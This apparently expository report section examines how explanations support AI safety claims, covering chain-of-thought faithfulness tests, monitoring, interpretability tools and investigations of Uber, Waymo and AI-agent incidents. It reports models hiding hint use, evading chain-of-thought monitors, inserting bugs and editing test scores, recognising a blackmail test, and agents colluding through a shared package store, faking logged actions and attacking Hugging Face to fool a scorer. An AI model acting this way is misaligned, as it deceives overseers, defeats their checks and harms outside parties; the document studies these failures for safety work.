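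The trial evidence on this second use is mixed. Senoner and colleagues found a gain, but the neurosurgeons and the clinicians given biased advice showed no significant improvement. The type of error may explain the difference. A radiologist can check a highlighted lesion by looking at it, but cannot tell from one X-ray that a model has learned to equate old age with pneumonia.

A trial of clinicians working with an AI and its heat maps can support a claim about how often that combination fails, even if the heat maps are unfaithful, because the trial counts correct diagnoses. The claim holds only where the AI errs about as often and in the same ways as it did in the trial. Similarly, hospitals license doctors based on examinations, supervised practice and a record of results, rather than on how well they explain individual diagnoses.

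## Experiments on explanations of language models

Large language models, which are networks trained to continue text, can explain their answers in words. Developers now train many of them to write out a long piece of reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. This training usually uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good final answers, and the resulting systems are called reasoning models. The model takes the chain of thought as input when it writes the answer, so the text can be part of what produced the answer, unlike a heat map, which a separate method produces after the decision. The chain of thought can still leave out something that affected the answer, and researchers have a simple test for such omissions.

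### The inserted-hint test

As with the hospital tags on the X-rays, researchers plant a cause that they know about. They put a multiple-choice question to the model and record its answer. Then they repeat the question with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought ought to acknowledge it. The faithfulness rate is

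$$\frac{\text{switches to the hinted option that the chain of thought acknowledges}}{\text{all switches to the hinted option}}$$

In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used six kinds of hint to test how often models' chains of thought mention the hints they use. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports their results as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones, so brevity does not explain the omissions. When reinforcement learning increased a model's use of the hints, its chains of thought mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

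Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Claude Sonnet 4, the judge, classified the chain of thought as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of switches. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did not predict its rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had measured. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the provider may have updated the model, and that his judge counted more kinds of statements as acknowledgements. Anyone who quotes a faithfulness rate in a safety case therefore has to state the wording of the hints and the judge's criterion.

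Young also classified every case by a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent only the unclear cases to three other language models. The results of the two methods differ most for the professor.

| Hint | Switches | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to phrase search and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
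| A professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took the answer from a database without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, whereas the phrase search accepted any mention of it. The chains of thought apparently almost always mentioned the professor, but in nearly half the cases they then presented the answer as if the model had worked it out independently. Such a text can alert a reader to a suspicious input, but it is misleading about why the model chose C.

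The lowest figure in the table may be too low. In a sixth condition, Young added no text and only moved the target option to the top of the list, and the models switched answers in 186 of 5,976 runs. Some of these switches were probably due to chance, since a model can change its answer to a hard question after any change to the prompt. If 186 of the 650 switches in the first row were also due to chance, there was no influence to acknowledge in those cases, and the acknowledgment rate for the rest would be about 50%.

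Even a reader who could rely on the chain of thought would need access to it, because the final answer often leaves out the hint. A rough keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it found the hint in 93% of the chains of thought and none of the final answers.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard benchmarks without planted hints. This addresses the objection that nobody plants hints in ordinary use. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with a different argument each time. Reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

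A chain of thought can support a claim about a single decision, and the hint tests indicate roughly how often that claim would be incomplete. The rates measure how often explanations fail on questions with planted hints, not how often the model's answers cause harm.

### Monitoring the chain of thought

Developers also run software that reads chains of thought and flags signs of misbehaviour. Such a monitor can work even when the chain of thought is unfaithful, provided that some sign appears when the model misbehaves. Some evidence suggests that signs of misbehaviour are more likely to appear than signs of other influences. In Young's table, the chains of thought acknowledged the rule-breaking hints more often than they acknowledged the professor or the earlier conversation. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and reported harmful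 hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time.

That advantage may be shrinking. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. The system card, OpenAI's report on its tests of the model, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

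OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from adversarial tests, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The drop is encouraging, but if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of it could be because Astra's chain of thought reveals less. To support a claim about the failure rate with a count of flags, a developer has to know what share of misbehaviour the monitor misses, and measure it again for each new model.

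Fortune (2026) reports a related worry about the design of Astra, which is a looped transformer. This design passes activations through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computation for each word it writes. The safety experts Fortune quotes fear that other companies will copy the technique and extend it until people cannot follow a model's reasoning at all, though they do not claim that it necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI itself concludes that developers need ways to audit a model that go beyond its chain of thought.

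### Building an attribution graph

An explanation can also come from the activations inside the network. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) shows how to graph the steps that led to one output on one prompt. It applies the method to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models.

Individual neurons make poor building blocks for such a graph because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the original's layers of neurons with a large dictionary of features, of which only a few hundred at most are typically active at any word. If $x^\ell$ is the vector of activations that layer $\ell$ reads, the features at that layer have the activations

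$$a^\ell = \text{JumpReLU}\bigl(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell\bigr)$$

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder's imitation of the layer's output is

$$\hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\, a^k$$

so a feature can contribute to its own layer and to all later ones. Training penalises the difference between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the true output, and also penalises having many active features. The largest dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features. The imitation is rough. With the transcoder in place of its neurons, the 18-layer model gave the same most likely next word as before on only half of a set of test prompts, from which the researchers had excluded the easiest.

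To explain one particular prompt, they correct the imitation. They add back whatever the transcoder got wrong at each layer, and they fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier words, at their values from the original run. The corrected copy then has exactly the original's output on this prompt. Because nothing else in the copy can change, the input to a feature $t$ is a plain sum over everything that feeds into it:

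$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of an earlier feature $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$. Each term becomes an arrow in the graph, and the arrows lead from the words of the prompt through the features to the output. The corrections appear as error nodes, which have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software removes the nodes that have little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explained. People then label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them, and group features that play the same role.

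For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Haiku's graph contains parallel paths. One estimates the sum at around 92. Another works out the last digit, with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" that promotes answers ending in 5. Together they give 95.

### Testing a graph by intervention

The researchers corrected the copy to make its output match the original's, so the match does not show that the original reaches that output in the same way. To check whether it does, they replace the activations of a group of features in the original network with their negatives, keep the attention patterns fixed, and see whether the later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

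For the addition problem, reversing the features for "ends in 6" suppressed the whole last-digit path and left the path for the size of the sum mostly intact. The output changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had calculated the last digit from 9 plus 9. Reversing the features for "ends in 9" should then have given 92, from 6 plus 6, but it gave 91. The experiments support the separate paths in the graph, but they don't fully confirm this account of what happens inside the last-digit path.

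These tests are coarse, because Ameisen and colleagues usually change whole groups of features and choose the range of layers in which the change has the greatest effect. In their more systematic comparisons, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching the first one off in the real network. When they made the same change in the copy and in the original, the effects were fairly similar one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Errors also compound across layers in the proofs based on a network's mechanism, which weakens the guarantees.

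A graph can expose an unfaithful chain of thought. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of this research, describes a mathematical example in which Claude started with the result and then worked out steps that led to it. Someone reading the written steps would have thought Claude had used them to reach the answer.

### What the graphs leave out

The Anthropic team got satisfying insight from its graphs on about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and the examples it published are successes. Several reasons for the failures matter for safety.

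Since the method fixes the attention patterns, it can't explain them. Haiku was asked which year the Second World War ended, with the options A (1776), B (1945) and C (1865), and chose B. The graph attributes this choice to a feature that marks B as the correct answer, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that some graphs are "essentially useless" because of this gap.

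Error nodes can also hide all the computation of interest. In one test, Haiku refused a deliberately misspelled request for malware. Almost all the graph's nodes at the misspelled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the source of the refusal. The transcoder approximates the network least accurately on unusual inputs, which are often the ones a safety reviewer most needs to understand.

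An ordinary graph shows only active features, but the explanation for a decision may depend on an inactive one. Ameisen and colleagues found that Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the question concerns a familiar person or fact. To explain why Haiku invented an answer, an investigator would need to find out what suppressed the "can't answer" features, but an ordinary graph omits those features.

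Later work has addressed the graphs' lack of explanations for attention patterns. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) add these explanations in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents a method that finds the signals behind each attention decision in a single run of the network, without building a model that imitates it. According to Neuronpedia, a site that hosts the graphs, groups at EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have joined Anthropic in replicating and extending the original method.

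Even a complete and accurate graph would support only a claim about a single decision. The interventions support that claim much better than a heat map does because they test causes directly, but they test them on the same prompt.

### From one prompt to the whole model

The transcoder also has connections that do not depend on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried to infer the model's general methods from these connections but mostly found them hard to understand. Because millions of features share the same activations, many pairs of features are strongly connected but never active together on real text, so their connections have no effect.

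Addition was an exception, because the researchers could check how each feature responded to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that they had mislabelled some features when looking only at sample texts. For example, they had thought that the feature for "6 plus 9" detected any sum ending in 5. They expect worse mistakes with features related to refusing harmful requests, where nobody can list all the cases.

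Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give up on tracing every step and look for the concepts that a model is using at a given moment. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures which words an activation tends to make the model write, now or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$ they compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

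where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation vector at position $t$, $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the vector in the last layer at the same or a later position, and the average runs over positions and a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and passing the result through the model's own output step gives a ranked list of words. A gradient for a single prompt would mix the model's general tendencies with details of that prompt, and averaging is meant to remove those details. The lens is thus a description of the whole model, but people still apply it to one prompt at a time.

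The lens can show words that do not appear in the output, such as "halfway" when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five. Beyond what random directions would explain, these readable concepts account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. According to Anthropic, a model that cannot use them still writes fluently and recalls simple facts, but loses its more complex abilities. Gurnee and colleagues found that suppressing them hurt mathematical problem-solving much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This gives some support to monitoring, because it suggests that on harder problems the written steps do part of the work these concepts would otherwise do.

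### Models with planted objectives

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the lens can detect a hidden disposition, using two models that other researchers had trained to misbehave. MacDiarmid and colleagues had taught the first to cheat on programming tasks, after which it misbehaved more widely. Later safety training made it behave well in conversation but not when it worked as a programming agent.

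On 40 ordinary programming requests, Gurnee and colleagues forced each reply to begin with "I" and read the lens at that word. The list for the faulty model included words such as "fake", "secretly" and "trick", while a normally trained version showed essentially none of them. The signal was weaker on words the model wrote freely and disappeared on requests unrelated to programming, so a reviewer who sampled only ordinary conversation would have found nothing.

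Marks and colleagues had trained the second model to exploit supposed biases in the software that scores its answers, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal this aim. They had then tested whether teams of auditors could discover the aim. The lens's top 25 words included "reward" and "bias" even on neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?", but never for a version of the model without the planted aim. An older lens, which assumes that all layers represent words in the same way, detected neither word.

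This improves on the attribution maps in one important way, because a reading on one prompt revealed a disposition that affects the model's behavior on other prompts. Such a reading can give a reviewer good reason to doubt a claim about all inputs, such as that the model never pursues a concealed aim, and to look for a counterexample. It doesn't support a claim about the failure rate, because the reviewer can't tell from the words how often the disposition leads to harm.

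Finding no sign of such a disposition with the lens would be only weak evidence that the model lacks one. The method detected them in two out of two attempts, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a detection rate of only 22%. The researchers also knew what to look for, whereas a reviewer who didn't would have had to pick out "reward" and "bias" from a list dominated by words like "chat" and "assistant". The lens can show only concepts that correspond to a single word or word fragment, and some of its lists make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised form of misbehaviour might not involve these readable concepts at all.

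Training can change what appears in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted its work and asked for them. In tests without interruptions, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the lens. The model also became more honest about software bugs it had supposedly fabricated, and its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the implanted concepts raised the score back to 0.22, which shows that they influenced what the model did. But if developers trained a model directly to produce reassuring readings, its behaviour might not improve.

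### Audits of models before release

Anthropic also used the lens to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, and Gurnee and colleagues describe four cases from that audit. In the first, the model failed to find a bug in a program, inserted one and prepared to present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" as the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before any word related to deception had appeared in the model's text. In the second, the model was asked to improve a system but instead edited a file of the system's test scores, and the lens showed "manipulation". In the third, the model replaced a tool's wrong output without saying so, and in the fourth, it treated its own subagent's approval as a human's.

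Each of these claims concerns a single decision in a particular run. Someone who read the full record could have seen that the model had edited the score file, but the lens adds evidence that this was not an innocent mistake. It could also direct an auditor to the relevant part of a long record. We cannot estimate from four selected cases how often "fake" or "manipulation" appears while a model works honestly, and the attribution maps of sound networks show why an auditor needs to know that.

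The most important result for safety claims is about the tests themselves. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a well-known test in which an assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who plans to shut the assistant down is having an affair. In 180 runs across six versions of this story, the model never attempted blackmail. If those runs were independent and typical of real use, they would put the rate of blackmail attempts below about 1.7% with 95% confidence.

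The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, and in 71% of runs the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After the researchers removed the directions for such words from its activations, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%). In most runs it still refused, often on ethical grounds.

The experiment shows that the 180 clean runs depended partly on the model's recognising the test. The 7% figure does not estimate what the model would do in a real company, because the network was altered from the one Anthropic released and the story is still invented. A failure-rate claim needs trials from the operating conditions, which a test that the model can recognise does not provide. Analysing the model's internals exposed a false assumption behind the failure-rate claim but could not supply the correct rate.

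## What investigations of real failures have established

After a real failure, investigators trace the harm back to a cause, the developer fixes that cause, and the system usually returns to service. The investigation then serves as evidence for the developer's claim that the system will not fail in the same way again.

How much that claim covers depends on the repair. Suppose investigators trace a collision to the flawed braking monitor's faulty square, and the developer corrects the score inside it. The monitor now brakes at those inputs, but it may have a second faulty square that nobody has found. The developer could instead add a rule outside the network that applies the brakes whenever the closing speed exceeds 0.5, whatever the score. Provided the speed sensor works, this rule prevents failures to brake above that speed, including those caused by undiscovered faulty squares.

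### The death in Tempe

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, published the official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The agency's investigators had a moment-by-moment record of what the system detected and planned, and video of the operator from a camera inside the car.

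The timeline below combines two summaries, by Smart Cities Dive and in *Blind Spot*. Lidar is a sensor that measures distance with lasers.

| Seconds before impact | What the system registered | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | An object, for the first time | Drove on |
| 5.6 to 1.5 | Changing labels for the object, including "vehicle" and "other" | Reset its tracking at each change of label |
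| 1.5 | An unmoving object partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | By lidar, a moving bicycle on a collision course | Dropped the plan and began to slow gradually |
| 0.2 | | Alerted the operator |

At 40 miles per hour, a car travels about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds and about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds. Smart Cities Dive includes "pedestrian" among the changing labels, but Bus & Motorcoach News quotes an NTSB finding that the system never accurately classified Herzberg as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Each new label reset the tracking, so the system had no record of her past positions to show that she was moving into the car's lane.

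When the system finally detected the danger, it could not respond adequately. KPBS (2019) reported that Uber had not designed the braking system to avoid an imminent collision. Its developers had disabled emergency braking and steering because these behaved erratically, and Volvo's own emergency braking did not operate while the computer was driving. The operator therefore had to intervene, but she was looking down towards her phone. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash.

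The investigators did not need an explanation of a network's weights to reach these findings. They could read the labels and the planned manoeuvres, and engineers could say which design choices connected the two. They did not need to know why the software classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle, because an object moving sideways into the lane is a hazard under any label. The reason for the wrong labels would matter more for estimating how often the system mislabels pedestrians, but a few seconds of data from one night could not establish that rate.

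Uber then changed its software extensively. It told the NTSB that the new version would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact, according to Fortune (2019). This claim covers one recorded event and comes from a company that wanted to resume testing. It is still useful, because the recorded event becomes a test that every later version has to pass. But the developers had disabled emergency braking because it behaved erratically, so a version that brakes more readily might also brake for no reason. To claim that the new software was safer overall, Uber would have needed to count both failures to brake and unnecessary braking over many miles.

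Some possible repairs would prevent a much wider range of failures than others. Teaching the software to expect pedestrians outside crosswalks would address one trigger. Keeping an object's past positions when its label changes would help with any object that the software has trouble classifying. Emergency braking that doesn't depend on the labels would cover still more cases, including errors that nobody has yet seen.

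The NTSB also found causes outside the software. Uber's unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, and less than five months before the crash it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB recommended that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, require safety self-assessments from companies testing such systems on public roads and continually evaluate those assessments (NHTSA 2020, replying to the NTSB). Better oversight might catch many kinds of fault, but nobody can predict which ones.

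### Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses

The repair of Waymo's driverless taxis has a longer public record. On 22 September 2025, one of them came out of a side street in Atlanta and stopped beside a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The taxi then drove around the front of the bus, past the stop arm and close to children who were getting off. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an evaluation on 17 October. NHTSA reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that vehicles covering about two million miles a week had very probably done the same before.

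Waymo gave its explanation in December, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A long-standing feature stops the vehicles from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August changed how they predict what other road users intend to do. Afterwards, a vehicle that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on. Waymo's engineers found this in October while analysing an increase in such passes. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed new software in all 3,067 affected vehicles that prioritised staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of its way. It decided on a formal recall on 2 December.

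Again, the explanation did not depend on individual weights. Waymo had a rate that rose after a particular release, and a recorded intermediate result ("impeding a priority vehicle") that explained the behaviour. This is good evidence for one cause, although it comes from the manufacturer. The company linked 12 police citations between 25 September and 14 November to that cause and reported no collisions.

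The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 citations by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025), so at least eight were not among those 12. Those eight had a different cause, or one that Waymo had not established when it filed its report. In a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district complained that five of the first 19 violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. Those five are weak evidence against the repair because some vehicles did not get the new software until 17 November, but the twentieth citation came after every vehicle had it.

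According to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), the Austin total was 23 by late January 2026. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed for the problem.

One of the January incidents clearly happened differently. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about a pass in Austin on 12 January. The Waymo vehicle was the first to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the vehicle drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The November software change could hardly have prevented this, because the vehicle had stopped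 correctly and drove on only after a person gave it a wrong answer.

Waymo had given another explanation in October, saying that the vehicle in Atlanta had approached from an angle at which the bus's lights and stop sign were not visible, as ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reported. A vehicle may therefore pass a stopped school bus because it calculates that it is in the way, because a remote assistant misjudges the scene, or because it can't see the signals. The recall's central change removes only the first of these causes. The release also contained other improvements to behaviour around school buses, but the recall report does not describe them.

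On 9 November 2026 NHTSA announced a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said it had finished the repair. In the query, which is not a finding of fault, NHTSA will assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The NTSB opened a separate inquiry in January 2026 that could take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so the agency may not determine a probable cause before early 2027.

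The repair may have made the vehicles pass stopped school buses less often, even if most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for only about nine weeks, from mid-September to mid-November 2025, whereas almost a year passed between the repair and the query. If the vehicles had kept passing buses at the same rate, about four fifths of the incidents would have come after the repair, even allowing for the summer holidays. A smaller share would mean that the rate had fallen. The later incidents still refute the claim that repaired vehicles never pass a stopped school bus.

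Waymo's record since March is harder to judge. Its chief safety officer said in January that the vehicles meet thousands of school buses a week. If that means 2,000 a week, then 20 weeks of school without a violation would put the rate below about one violation per 13,000 encounters, with 95% confidence. But a citation requires a working camera on the bus and a report to the police, so violations can go uncited. The period also starts just after the last known citation, which makes the record look better than it would over a period chosen in advance.

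The same figures suggest why testing before release could have missed the fault. Twelve citations in about seven weeks, at 2,000 encounters a week, is roughly one citation per 1,200 encounters. At that rate, Waymo would have needed about 3,500 random encounters with school buses for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. Now that the cause is known, engineers can test for it by simulating a stopped bus and making the software calculate that it is in the way. This is a far more efficient way to find this fault, but it would not detect a remote assistant giving the wrong answer.

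Austin's school district had asked Waymo not to operate during the hours when children get on and off buses. This would have prevented nearly all cases of its vehicles passing stopped school buses, whatever was wrong with the software or the remote assistants. The district said Waymo refused. The company would have lost its morning and afternoon business on school days. Repairs that remove a class of failures often require giving up some use of the system.

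Fixing every fault involving school buses would still not fix other faults. In May 2026 Waymo filed another recall because on faster roads its vehicles might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a language model that can use software tools for hours or days without supervision. OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must exploit one specified weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI invited outside investigators, who reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).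 Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them used a shared store of software packages as a message board, communicating by creating directory names in it. About 700 later took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 of the messages and files from this board, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions with their full chains of thought. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, and the investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. They therefore used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search and summarise the material, and they read selected passages themselves.

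#### The inferred motive

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified weakness. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Within hours of the board's creation, they had worked out how to generate the flags, but their reasoning and messages show that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", with the agents looking for ways to deceive it and stealing answers only a lesser aim. In fact, OpenAI had not set up any check on how flags were obtained, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

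The evidence for this motive is fairly strong because it includes the agents' messages on the board and their actions, as well as their chains of thought, which can omit what influenced a model. Agents who only wanted answers had little reason to continue once they could generate every flag. The agents also showed no interest in falsifying their chains of thought, although they worked hard to falsify their recorded actions. Many wrote plainly in their reasoning that they wanted to mislead the scorer.

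Wijk and colleagues are more cautious about the details. GPT-5.6 Sol missed a large amount of data in one early analysis and invented differences between two datasets in another. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's innocent-looking description of a malicious file change was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues did not notice GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they are not confident that they would have, and they are less sure they understand this incident than simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports Greenblatt's worry that future investigations will be even harder because models may be inclined to sabotage them.

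The findings also need to be read with care because OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions that the investigation would cover, and could redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they say so. They also admit that their wish not to deter companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their editing decisions.

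#### Two repairs

OpenAI had already tried one repair before the attack. Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* that agents had been leaving one another notes in the package store since training runs in May, and by late May had used a weakness in it to reach the internet. After an outage on 4 July, OpenAI paused some evaluations and fixed the weakness that had given agents administrator access. On 6 July it replaced the store with a clean copy, which erased the messages, and on 7 July it approved a restart. By the afternoon of 8 July agents were communicating through the new store, and by the end of the period Wijk and colleagues studied, some had regained administrator access.

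This is the clearest case of a repair that removed only one trigger. It fixed a particular weakness, but agents could still write things to the new store that other agents could read. Wijk and colleagues found agents exchanging information through several of the store's functions, and also through outside services and datasets on Hugging Face. Blocking these channels one at a time would not work. Giving each agent its own isolated copy of the store would remove every channel through the store, but it would make experiments slower and more expensive.

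After the attack, OpenAI deactivated the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, encrypted it and restricted access to it. Mother Jones reports that the company also said it had slowed some research and strengthened its security and monitoring. Withdrawing the research model prevents it from repeating the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for most of the remaining agents, was already in public use. The METR investigation did not assess whether the new security measures are effective enough.

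The investigation also did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. Wijk and colleagues explain why these agents, with these tasks and this message board, attacked Hugging Face. The impossible tasks and the imagined scorer gave the agents a reason to cheat, but their willingness to attack an outside company in order to cheat came from somewhere in training. Replacing the impossible tasks would remove an important trigger but not that willingness, which could lead to another attack when a model can't complete a task honestly.

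We can't estimate a failure rate from the investigation either. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board around the start of the attack joined in, but these agents were already cooperating to cheat. The 700 attackers were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, but that share depends on how many agents had impossible tasks and happened to find the board. OpenAI had also selected the transcripts by searching for traces of the intrusion or of contact with the board.

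The explanation does provide a design for a test. A developer could run agents on possible and impossible tasks in a sealed copy of the same environment and count how often they contact one another or attack a simulated outside company. The developer could then compare new models with old ones and see whether a change in training had any effect, but would still need to check whether the models recognised the test.

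### The records an investigation needs

All three investigations relied on record-keeping set up before the failure. Uber's system stored labels and plans along with its outputs. Waymo could connect a rise in incidents with a change in August only because it knew which software release each vehicle was running. In Austin, the NTSB could identify the remote assistant's "No" as the turning point because it had the prompt and the reply. With only a log of the network's inputs and outputs, the vehicle's decision to drive on would have looked like a perception error.

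Some of the most useful records came from outside the developer. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded violations, so the district could count them itself and compare them with the company's assurances.

The chain of thought is important evidence of why a language-model agent acted as it did. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's left on a little-used German wiki during a web research task. The researchers believe this was separate from the Hugging Face attack. They could see that the agents were sharing answers and ways around their restrictions, but OpenAI holds the chains of thought, so they offer their account of what happened only as a best guess. They couldn't tell whether the task was part of training or testing.

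The agents in the Hugging Face case could also interfere with the records. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain faked actions, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful ones would be harder to find. Most transcripts also lacked some activity, partly because restarts of the agents' working environments had erased it, and none had exact times for individual actions. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They could make that estimate only because they had two sets of records to compare, so a developer should keep at least one log where the agents cannot reach it.

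The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to look further back and establish whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Such an investigation would also need training records from long before the incident, including which behaviour was rewarded, so developers have to decide to keep these records before they know anything has gone wrong.

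## How safety cases and regulators use explanations

A developer applying for approval usually has no failure to investigate yet. For explanations to count as evidence at that stage, the developer has to attach each one to a particular claim in the safety case. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest published example. Its model predicts when a patient in intensive care can come off a mechanical ventilator, the same task McDermid and colleagues had used to compare two networks.

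### A safety case for the ventilator model

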